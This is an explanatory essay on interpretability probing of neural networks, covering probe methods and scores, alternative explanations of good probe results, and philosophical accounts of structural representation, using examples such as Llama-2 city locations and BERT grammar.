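# Whether probing results show that neural network features represent the facts they track

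## What a probe is and what its success leaves open

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some fact from the internal activity of a neural network. For example, researchers might give a language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) the name "Oslo", record the numbers it computes internally, and test whether a simple formula turns those numbers into Oslo's latitude. If the formula also works for cities that weren't used to fit it, the network's activity tracks location, meaning that it varies reliably with where a city is. Many researchers then make the further claim that the network *represents* location.

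Probing is one of the main methods of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Claims that language models represent grammar, geography, truth or emotion rest largely on it. But a probe can succeed for several reasons, most of which don't require the network to represent anything.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and produces a new list, which is the layer's activation for a given input. A list of d numbers also marks a point in a space of d dimensions, so people call this list an activation vector and talk about its geometry. In Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

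A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Every layer then adds something to that vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some technical details, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

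h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f comes from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. So when the model processes "New York City", the vector at "City" starts as a vector for that word alone and, after many layers, becomes a sum that also depends on "New" and "York". After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Probing studies usually take their activations from this running sum, called the residual stream.

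A direction in activation space is also a list of d numbers, v. Multiplying an activation h by v entry by entry and adding up the products gives how far h lies along that direction. Networks often seem to store properties as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts the standard example from word vectors: "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman", as if one direction encoded gender. But one set of word vectors that scored 75% on analogies of this kind scored below 30% on a larger test. Some properties also don't lie along a line. Lee and colleagues list studies in which the days of the week form a circle. The word "feature" covers any direction, region or single neuron whose activity varies with some property.

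### How to run a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks without changing the networks, and compared the classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the deepest layer probed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, finds the idea slightly earlier, in two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors.

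The best-known study of city locations, by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, shows the usual steps.

1. Label the inputs. Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, with the latitude and longitude of each.
2. Record the activations. They ran every name through Llama-2 and saved the vector at the name's last token, layer by layer. For any one layer this gives a table A with one row per place.
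3. Fit the probe. A linear probe predicts y = Wh + b, where h is the activation, W holds the weights and b is a constant. For a quantity such as latitude the usual method is ridge regression, which picks the W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term is the squared error against the true values Y. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit accidents of the training items. For categories such as true and false, logistic regression does the same job: it converts Wh + b into probabilities and picks the W that makes the correct labels most probable.
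4. Score the probe on items held out of the fitting.

Probes are often scored by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy is the share of held-out items that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the chosen cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for truth gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies two of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true–false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

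For quantities the usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Take four held-out cities with an average latitude of 13 degrees.

| City | True latitude | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 50 | 100 | 2,209 |
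| Cairo | 30 | 36 | 36 | 289 |
| Quito | 0 | 8 | 64 | 169 |
| Melbourne | −38 | −26 | 144 | 2,601 |
| Sum | | | 344 | 5,268 |

R² is 1 − 344/5,268, or about 0.93, even though this probe misses every city by more than 600 kilometres. The score is high because the cities are so spread out over the globe that even a rough sorting removes most of the squared error. A probe that does no better than guessing the average location scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

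Gurnee and Tegmark report that, for places around the world, linear probes reached an R² of 0.88 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 on the largest. Within New York City, the best linear probe reached only 0.36. More flexible, nonlinear probes barely improved on the world result, so Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the information is present in linear form.

### Two meanings of "representation"

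People in machine learning routinely call any activation a representation. "The model's representation of Oslo" then means the vector that the network produced for "Oslo", and nobody needs an experiment to show that it exists. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) distinguishes this usage from the one in the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation helps to explain what a system does. Saying that a network represents a property in this second sense supports claims such as "without this representation, it would have failed at the task".

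Harding's example is a language model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The proposal may be false, but it is worth testing only if something inside the model can stand for a word's part of speech, affect the output, and be wrong. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property. To represent the property, they must also be used by the model and be capable of getting the property wrong.

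Researchers can easily confuse two senses of "represent". They may probe a model's "representations", meaning its activations, get a good score, and conclude that the model "represents" the property, which is a much stronger claim and the one in dispute.

### Five explanations of a good score

Three cases come up often in this dispute. The first is the location of cities, probed in Llama-2. In the second, Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes can read the truth of statements from language models. In the third, Li and colleagues worked with Othello, a game of black and white discs, and in 2022 recovered the board from a network that had received only lists of moves.

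In each case, the probe scored well on held-out items, so luck is unlikely, but at least five other explanations remain possible. More than one of them may account for part of the score.

**The probe may contain the fact itself.** A probe has its own weights and is trained on labels, so some of the knowledge may end up in the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how this could happen with their own result. Suppose the network has only one direction per country, active for places in that country. A linear probe could weight each direction by the latitude of the country's centre, which would put every city near the middle of its country. The probe would score highly, but it would have learned the map from the labels, and the network would represent only which country each place belongs to.

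One check is a control task, which assigns arbitrary labels to the inputs and tests how well the probe learns them. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) count only the difference between the real score and the control score. Another check is to probe an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, even its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

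To address the country problem, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with a whole country left out. They then measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a city's true location than the city's own predicted position was. For the largest Llama-2, leaving the country out raised that share from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random predictions. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to other countries, but not in the right absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network has learned the geometry. That seems about right, since directions for regions that cross borders could produce the same pattern.

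**The input already contained the fact.** Layers can only rearrange the information in an input, not add to it. In Alain and Bengio's example, the pixels of a savannah photograph already determine whether it contains a lion, and a good network puts that information in a form that lets a simple classifier find the lion. So the useful comparison for a probe is with a simple model that doesn't use the network's activations.

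Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, made that comparison by predicting coordinates from the spelling of place names, using counts of two- to four-letter sequences. Spelling alone reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, well below Llama-2's 0.91. For New York City, though, spelling and numerals gave 0.33, with an uncertainty range of 0.29 to 0.37. The published 0.36 falls within that range, so it is no evidence of a street-level map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, instead used static embeddings, which are fixed word vectors computed from which words occur together. They reached 0.50 to 0.59 on world coordinates. These vectors add knowledge that is not in the name itself, but it is knowledge about word use, and the name is not processed beyond averaging. In both comparisons, only the margin above the baseline can be credited to the network.

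**The probe detects something that correlates with the fact.** True statements may also be more plausible than false ones, or more common in print. A probe that detected plausibility would look like a truth probe on any dataset where plausibility and truth correlate. Country membership correlates with latitude in the same way, so this explanation overlaps with the one in which the probe itself computes the fact.

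Separating a fact from a property that usually accompanies it requires items that have one without the other, such as true statements that sound unlikely. Testing the probe on a different kind of material also helps. Garg found that a text-only classifier trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.49, no better than chance, on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the published truth probes reached 0.97. Wording therefore doesn't explain this result, but plausibility still might, because it could separate true from false statements in both sets.

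A network may carry information it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe could still tell past from present in the simplest of these networks 82% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and it did just as well on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with, because scores fell sharply when training started from random vectors instead.

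A low probe score is also poor evidence that an activation is irrelevant to a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the parts of the activation belonging to the objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the corresponding parts, but those parts had no influence on the answer.

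Researchers can tell whether a network uses the information a probe finds only by deliberately changing the network's activations. If they remove the information and the network performs exactly as before, the network probably either was not relying on that information or had another copy elsewhere. Inspecting the probe's weights is not enough. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features closest to a truth probe's direction need not be those that drive the model's answers.

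**The network represents the fact and uses it.** Most probing studies aim to establish this explanation, which makes a prediction that the others do not. If researchers replace the part of the activation that carries Oslo's location with the part that carries Cairo's, and change nothing else, the network's answers about climate, neighbouring countries and distances should become the answers for Cairo. A loss of performance would be weaker evidence, since almost any damage to an activation can cause one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that a plain probe identifies what can be decoded, and that it becomes evidence about the network's workings once researchers use the direction it found to intervene. Even a successful swap needs to be combined with the other checks, because swapping the part that carries the city's country would change many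 of the same answers.

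## What it takes for an inner structure to represent something outside it

Suppose that replacing one of a network's internal states with another turned its answers about Oslo into answers about Cairo. The network would be using information about where Oslo is, but it might still have nothing like a map. People who say that a language model has learned geography often mean that its internal states for different cities are arranged the way the cities are, and that the model relies on this arrangement.

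Philosophers of cognitive science have long debated the same claim about brains, under the name "structural representation". Their usual example is a road map, where dots stand for towns and the distances between dots stand for distances between towns, so a driver can plan a route without leaving the house. On Chris Swoyer's 1991 account, such representations are valuable because people can reason about them directly and draw conclusions about what they depict.

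### A map that preserves relations

A structural correspondence involves a set of internal states s, a set of outside items, a relation V among the states, a relation H among the items, and a function f that assigns an item to each state. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, adopts the definition that the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave in 2018. The states correspond to the items if f covers all the items and, for every pair of states,

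V(sᵢ, sⱼ) ↔ H(f(sᵢ), f(sⱼ))

The double arrow means "if and only if". Suppose a network's states for Oslo, Cairo, Quito and Melbourne lie at 3, 2, 1 and 0 along some direction in activation space. Let V be the relation "further along the direction than" between states, and H the relation "further north than" between cities. V and H agree on all twelve ordered pairs of cities. If the states for Cairo and Quito swapped places, V and H would agree on only ten.

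V and H can be quite different relations. A wax figure of Abraham Lincoln resembles him by having the same height and arm length. In a thermostat, by contrast, a strip made of two metals bends further as the room warms, so degrees of bending correspond to degrees of heat although bending is nothing like heat. In 2004, O'Brien and Opie called this kind of correspondence second-order resemblance. Their definition, which Facchin quotes in full in *Are generative models structural representations?*, is looser than Shea's because it covers only some of the objects and relations. It also requires only that H hold wherever V holds, not the reverse. Read literally, the definition would be met even by a relation V that never held between any two states.

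O'Brien and Opie are stricter than Shea on another point, because they require a one-to-one map, in which each state corresponds to exactly one city and vice versa. Such a map is an isomorphism if it preserves relations in both directions. Shea requires only a homomorphism, which allows several states to stand for the same city. That suits language models better, because the vector at "Oslo" changes with the words before it, so one city has many states.

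A homomorphism still places strict conditions on those states. If s₁ and s₅ both map to Oslo, they must stand in V to exactly the same other states, because in each case V has to match what is true of Oslo. Since Oslo isn't further north than itself, neither state can lie further along the direction than the other, so both must be at exactly the same point on it. Real activations almost never are, so in practice the most anyone can find is an approximate correspondence.

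Neither kind of map allows one state to stand for two cities. If a network has a single state for "somewhere in Norway", no function maps its states to cities, though one may map them to countries. *Neural Representations Unobserved* compares this fault to a map with one dot for both Paris and Rome, and distinguishes it from a map that gives each city its own dot but puts Rome north of Paris. Both faults lower a probe's score, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which fault is present.

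### Why a match alone proves little

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that such knowledge is nearly empty, because a set of things can be given any structure that its size allows. Rudolf Carnap independently ran into much the same problem that year.

The argument is easy to carry out with four internal states, a, b, c and d, and four cities. Pair them at random:

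| State | City |
|---|---|
| a | Quito |
| b | Oslo |
| c | Melbourne |
| d | Cairo |

Suppose four states, a, b, c and d, are paired with Quito, Oslo, Melbourne and Cairo, in that order. The first city is north of the second in six pairs: Oslo–Cairo, Oslo–Quito, Oslo–Melbourne, Cairo–Quito, Cairo–Melbourne and Quito–Melbourne. Replacing each city with its state gives (b, d), (b, a), (b, c), (d, a), (d, c) and (a, c). If V is defined as the relation that holds between exactly those pairs of states, then V matches "north of" perfectly, even though nobody has measured anything. The same method works for all 24 ways of pairing the states with the cities, and for any other relation among the cities. It would also work for four neurons or four pebbles, because it only requires that there are as many of them as there are cities.

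The trick depends on being free to choose both the pairing and the relation. If a researcher instead pairs each state with the city whose name produced it, and settles on V beforehand, say "higher activity in this particular neuron", the match can fail. A random ordering of four states has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the cities' order from north to south, and a random ordering of ten has a chance of about 1 in 3.6 million.

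Probing falls between these cases. The inputs fix the pairing, but the researcher finds the relation by fitting a direction to the labels. In the smallest Llama-2 model, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, there is a direction for every possible order of up to 4,096 cities, provided that no city's vector is a weighted sum of the others. So Newman's problem is a practical one for anyone who scores a probe on the items used to fit it. Testing the probe on held-out cities largely solves the problem, because those cities had no part in choosing the direction. A good held-out score means that the correspondence is not an artefact of free choice. But the researcher picked out the relation, and the network may not use it.

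### When a system exploits the match

In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Shea proposed the now usual remedy, that a correspondence helps settle what a system represents only if the system uses it, and therefore only if the system can use it. Williams applies this idea to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) and splits it into causal sensitivity and success relevance.

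Causal sensitivity requires that the internal relation V make a difference to the system's later processing. Shea's example of a relation that fails this condition is the difference in colour between neurons. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and somebody could map them to objects in the room so that these differences matched some relation among the objects. But nothing in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as an input, so the colours don't represent anything.

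Researchers can easily show that a model's processing is sensitive to an activation by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Showing that it is sensitive to a relation between activations takes more evidence. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who asked language models for the capitals of countries. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activation, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries. It could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. So adding the same vector seems to have a similar effect on many different activations. Williams also speculates that the model may compute the offset between two points, such as those for France and Paris.

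The other half of the remedy, success relevance, requires that the external things in the correspondence affect whether the system succeeds at its task. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to those internal distances, but the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches flies, so the match explains nothing about the frog.

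Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, turn this into a causal claim that an experiment could test. They treat how closely the inner structure matches its target as one variable and the system's success at its task as another. The match is causally relevant if improving it makes the system more successful and degrading it makes the system less successful. The manipulation must not affect success by any other route. If a drug scrambled a rat's internal map but also made the rat dizzy, a drop in success wouldn't show that the map mattered, because the dizziness could have caused it. They add that the effect holds only within a range, because a map that copied every detail would be too cumbersome to use.

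Calling a behavior successful requires a standard, and Williams follows Shea in looking for that standard in the system's history. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually flies. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do. There is a separate dispute about whether a language model's training sets any standard beyond the text itself.

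Artiga's version of the test adds a control in which the experimenter weakens the match between the *relations* while leaving each state tied to its own item. The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, shows why this is needed. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the area resembles a map. One explanation is that cells with nearby receptive fields need strong connections, and short connections use less energy. If that is the whole explanation, moving the cells around while keeping their connections would leave vision as good as before, and the brain would not be using the layout. A plot of a language model's activations could likewise show a world map whose layout the model does not use.

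### Place cells in the rat

The best-known candidate for an exploited correspondence is in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when a rat is in a particular spot. One cell may fire only in the top right corner of an enclosure and another only halfway down the left side.

A researcher who records from enough place cells can work out where a rat is, much as one can work out latitude with a probe. This doesn't show that the rat uses the cells as a map. It could learn to press a lever whenever the cell for the top-right corner fires, without its brain relating that cell to any other. The cells also aren't arranged in the hippocampus the way the places are arranged in space.

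The relevant relation between place cells is co-activation. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, so the strength of co-activation corresponds to nearness. This matters most when the rat is still. While it rests, its place cells fire in sequences that trace routes it has taken, and shortly before it sets off, they often trace a route to food. In several models of route planning that Williams cites, the network of place cells runs in this way, without input about the rat's current position, to find the shortest path to a goal.

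If those models are right, the rat meets both conditions. Its planning depends on which cells activate which, and it treats any such link as a step along a route. Its success also depends on whether those links match the layout of its surroundings. If the cells for two distant places activated each other as readily as the cells for neighbouring places do, the rat would plan a short cut that doesn't exist. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that researchers usually test this ability in mazes without reliable outside landmarks, so the rat can't simply steer by what it sees.

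The planning step is the weakest part of the case. Recordings show the sequences, but the idea that rats choose a route by comparing them comes largely from models. *Neural Representations Unobserved* goes further, concluding that nobody has yet observed a structural representation in single neurons, neural maps or activation spaces. Its argument relies on the two faults described earlier: states that stand for several things at once and relations that fail to match. It also assumes a one-to-one map, so part of the disagreement is about how exact a correspondence has to be.

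### Detectors and maps

A detector is a state that reliably occurs under some condition and sets off a response, such as the firing of a cell in a frog's visual system when a fly passes, which triggers the tongue. Many philosophers deny that detectors represent anything, arguing that they are only links in a causal chain. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives the example of a gun's firing pin. Its position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason, yet nobody thinks guns contain representations. Structural representations were supposed to be better candidates because they work like maps.

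Facchin argues that they are no better, because some detectors meet the same conditions. In a thermostat, for example, the order of the metal strip's lengths matches the order of the room's temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had already answered that the thermostat doesn't exploit this match. If a medium length went with cold, a long one with warm and a short one with hot, the heating would still work, as long as each length occurred at its own temperature and triggered the right response.

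Facchin accepts this but points to a different relation, order in time. If the room goes from cold to warm to hot while the strip goes through its states for cold, hot and warm, in that order, the thermostat will malfunction. Facchin concludes that every working detector relies on at least this correspondence, since its states have to follow the same order as the outside conditions.

The argument shows that a detector can't work without a match in time. But changing the order disrupts the detector only because it puts the strip in its "hot" state while the room is merely warm, which breaks the link between each state and its temperature. Artiga's control rules out that kind of manipulation. A simple thermostat also has no part that compares one state of the strip with the next. The match in time looks like a by-product of correct detection, and Facchin says that it holds purely because the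 detector indicates correctly.

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, argue that the difference between structural representations and detectors is one of degree, with detectors as a limiting case. If the frog's cell is stimulated when no fly is present, the tongue still shoots out. If the thermostat's strip is glued in place, it still controls the furnace. In both cases the internal state determines what the system does, and the match with the world explains only whether the system succeeds. Nirshberg and Shapiro are right that an appeal to success can't separate maps from detectors, since both need some match to succeed. But we can separate them by whether their success depends on relations between states.

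An example from Robert Cummins (1996) illustrates this difference. A toy car drives through a maze without detecting the walls. As it moves, cogs on its rear axle pull a card past a pin, which follows a slot in the card and turns the front wheels. The car gets through because the bends in the slot match the order and relative spacing of the bends in the maze. A second car senses its position at every moment and looks up the steering angle for that position in a list, which could be stored in any order. The two cars might drive identically, but only the first relies on the spacing of the bends in its slot.

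Artiga complains that philosophers use "structural representation" for several different things. He starts with a broad definition and considers several ways to narrow it. The table gives the first four versions, each stricter than the one before. A further restriction, off-line use, requires that the system be able to use the structure without current input from the thing it stands for.

| Definition | What it requires | An example that qualifies |
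|---|---|---|
| 1 | The correspondence explains how the system succeeds by using its states | A cricket's on–off cell for the ultrasound of bats |
| 2 | The system also uses the relations between the states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| 3 | Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that respond when two others fire in step, which may mark two features as belonging to one object |
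| 4 | The system also performs different mathematical operations on the states | An animal steering by the difference between a remembered view and the present one |

The cricket's cell fires, say, 50 times as fast when "on" as when "off". If an injection raised that to 100 times, and the cell still switched on only for ultrasound, crickets would escape from bats as often as before. They don't use the relation between the two states, so the cell fails the second definition. The bee meets that definition. If a child painted all the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there would learn to link pink with nectar, and the link would stop leading them to nectar once the paint had gone. Their success depends on whether the connection between two internal states matches a lasting connection between colour and food. But bees probably have no separate component that responds to the strength of that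 connection, which the third definition requires.

Artiga draws a dilemma from this. A broad definition admits simple detectors and so can't mark out a special class of representations. A narrow one may exclude them, but then the added conditions may provide the explanation, and what remains may not be a single scientific kind. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, accepts a broad class, holding that structural representations are simply analog ones, with thermometers as a typical case. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, defend a narrower class, arguing that a representational mechanism must be able to evaluate its information, for example by checking several sources against each other. A typewriter doesn't qualify because it responds to every keystroke without being able to check any of them.

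Artiga's doubts matter more for developing a theory of mind than for testing a network. An experimenter needs to state which condition the experiment tested, but doesn't need one correct definition. The third definition is the natural standard for the claim that a model relies on an internal map, because it requires something in the model to respond to relations between states.

A probe for latitude usually tests for something weaker than structural representation. Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, distinguishes structural representation from what Peter Godfrey-Smith calls organisation, in which similar states stand for similar things. For example, honeybees signal the distance to nectar by the number of waggles in a dance, and more waggles mean a greater distance. The dances are ordered, but on Shea's account a bee that follows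 one dance doesn't compare it with another. Similarly, if a network processes one city name at a time, its states for northern cities might lie at one end of a direction even though it never relates one city to another. A question about two cities, such as which lies further north, gives the network a use for such a comparison. But a correct answer could still come from a stored sentence, so the researcher would have to alter the relation between the two states and see whether the answer changed.

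### Whether structure is needed at all

Informational accounts of representation do not require structure. On Fred Dretske's account from the 1980s, a state R indicates a condition C if C is certain given R (P(C | R) = 1). Dretske later required only that R make C more probable than it would otherwise be. To represent C, R must also have the function of indicating C, which it has if evolution, learning or a designer gave it a role in the system because it indicates C. Error is possible because a state with the function of indicating flies can occur when there is only a pellet. Harding's criteria for language models are also based on information, but add that the information must be used and that error must be possible.

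On such a view, Llama-2 could represent the latitudes of Oslo and Cairo without using any relation between them. That seems reasonable, because a pilot with a list of airport coordinates has information about each airport even if no one has drawn a map.

*Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation* (Brooke-Wilson, 2019) argues that correlation is not enough to show representation, even when researchers can tie it to behaviour. Suppose that people can judge how heavy objects are from pictures, and that a classifier can read mass from their brain activity. If their visual system registers only texture, and they infer likely weight from the texture of rock or paper, both the people and the classifier could do well even though nothing in vision represented mass. Researchers could also miss a real representation, because the brain may represent something in vision that never influences a decision.

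Brooke-Wilson's remedy is to look for relations. He adopts a theory by King and Gallistel, on which brain states represent features of the world if causal processes link the two and operations on the states mirror relations among the features:

f(x) * f(y) = f(x * y)

Here f maps a feature to its internal state, and the star stands for both an operation in the world and the matching operation inside the system. For example, a system that combines its states for 3 kilometres and 4 kilometres should arrive at its state for 7 kilometres. In the case of mass, researchers should also look for states for related quantities, such as volume, velocity and how far a falling object will dent a pillow, and check that the state for mass helps produce those predictions. A proxy for mass, such as texture, is unlikely to fit all of these relations.

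This is a good argument for collecting evidence about relations, but it doesn't show that representation always requires them. Someone who holds an informational account could try to separate mass from texture directly, using heavy objects that look like paper. Brooke-Wilson answers that abstract properties have too many correlates for researchers to remove them one by one. That is a practical difficulty, and it may be less severe in a neural network, where researchers can choose the inputs and change any activation. Shea himself accepts that some states represent because the system exploits a correlation, and others because it exploits a structure. In the rat, place cells represent places through correlation, and their co-activation represents nearness through structure.

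## Stating the claim so that an experiment could refute it

"Llama-2 represents latitude" could mean that someone can read latitude from the model's activations, that the model relies on this information when it answers questions, or that its activations for cities have the same arrangement as the cities. A result that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others. If researchers don't say beforehand which one they are testing, they can interpret almost any result as support.

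### Information, use and error

Harding wrote her criteria so that each could fail in an experiment. She splits the network in two at the layer under study. The earlier layers turn an input into an activation h, and the later layers turn h into an output. The output is scored on how well it performs the task. Let Z be a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Her three criteria are that h carries information about Z, that the later layers use this information to perform the task, and that h can misrepresent Z.

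For information, Harding uses a standard quantity called mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures how uncertain we are about the property before seeing the activation. H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. It is hard to calculate for activations with thousands of numbers, but a probe puts a limit on it. The usual loss for a probe that outputs probabilities is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. This loss equals H(Z | h) plus a penalty for every difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Z | h), and therefore

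I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that is always 90% confident and is right nine times out of ten has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the part of speech.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows that they carry at least 0 bits, which is true of any activations. A failed probe can therefore refute the claim that a probe of that kind can read the property, but not the claim that the activations carry information about it.

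To test whether a network uses the information about Z, researchers remove that information from an activation, leave everything else in it alone, and check whether the network's output gets worse. Harding counts an intervention as reducing the information if it makes probes for Z less certain, for example by lowering the probability they give to "verb" from 95% to 50%. Leaving everything else alone means that probes for other properties still give nearly the same outputs.

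In her example, BERT, a language model from Google, fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose that researchers remove BERT's information about which nouns are singular, and it loses this preference. That would suggest BERT had been using the information, but the same change may also have damaged its information about the structure of the sentence, including which noun goes with the verb. That damage alone could explain the loss.

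A network misrepresents Z on an input only if its activations carry information about Z but its later layers use them as if Z had the wrong value. Harding's test is to push the activation towards the true value and see whether the output improves. If BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it processed "waltzes" as a verb, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

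That result would be more convincing with a control, because the shift might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. In "Anna waltzes across the room", "waltzes" is a verb, so the same shift should make BERT less likely to accept the sentence. The network's errors also complicate the test for use, because removing a wrong value may improve the answer. Researchers should therefore expect removal to worsen the answer mainly on inputs where the network had the right value.

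### The probe is only a stand-in

Both interventions are supposed to change the information that later layers extract from an activation. Researchers can inspect every weight but still don't know how those layers extract it, because no separate part of the network computes the part of speech and passes the result on. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An intervention removes the information only if it makes the predictions less certain for every successful probe that plausibly models how those layers might extract it.

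Which probes are plausible is an open problem. Harding suggests that a plausible probe should have the same form as the later layers, so if those layers are linear, only linear probes qualify. Among probes that do equally well, she prefers the simplest.

A probe that is a poor stand-in for the later layers can make a true claim look false. If the probe finds latitude along one direction while the later layers read it along another, erasing the probe's direction may change nothing, and researchers will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use latitude. To reduce this risk, Harding recommends training several probes for each property. She also mentions switching off random parts of the activation during the probe's training, which encourages the probe to find every copy of the information.

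Checking that nothing else has changed is just as hard. Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so researchers have to choose the ones that might also explain the result. They can also compare their intervention with random changes of the same size. Harding accepts that if two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the network represents. She treats representation as a matter of degree, and her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions.

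### A diagram for world models

Harding's criteria don't ask where the information came from. A network could meet all of them for a property that was already obvious in its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add conditions to deal with this. They set out the claim as a diagram in which each arrow is a function:

```
data   ---f₁--->  internal state  ---f₂--->  output
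  ^                     |                      |
  α                     g                      r
  |                     v                      v
world  ---φ₁-->       model       ---φ₂-->   one aspect

of the output
```

The left half defines a world model. The function α produces data from the world, f₁ is the network's processing up to the chosen layer, and g reads the model from the internal state. Going from the world to the model by this route must give the same result as φ₁, which describes the world directly:

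φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circles mean "applied after", so α comes first and g last. In practice the two sides only need to agree approximately.

Their worked example is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the text was favourable. A simple cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

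In the diagram, the world contains the reviewers and their feelings, and α is the writing and collecting of reviews. The function g picks out the one unit, and φ₁ is a person's labelling of the reviewer's feelings. The equation means that the unit's output matches the person's label.

Without further limits, any network would satisfy the equation. Researchers could choose any g and define φ₁ as its output, much as Newman could find any structure in any set of things. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. The class for g might be linear functions or single units. The class for φ₁ is often functions that a person can describe or label, a criterion they admit is vague.

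### Learned, emergent, causal and local

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the data. For example, if a network receives successive positions of a pendulum, its representation of velocity doesn't count as learned, because subtracting one position from the next already gives a good estimate. Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps meet this condition, since word statistics already contain some geographic information.

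Whether the sentiment neuron passes depends on what counts as equally simple. It passes easily if compared with a single character of the review, because no one character reveals the tone. But Radford and colleagues list an earlier classifier, based on words and short phrases, that got 91.87% of the IMDB reviews right, less than half a percentage point below the unit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier classifier had to fit many weights to labelled reviews, whereas the unit needed only a cut-off. Still, the unit's high score is weak evidence that the network did anything sophisticated.

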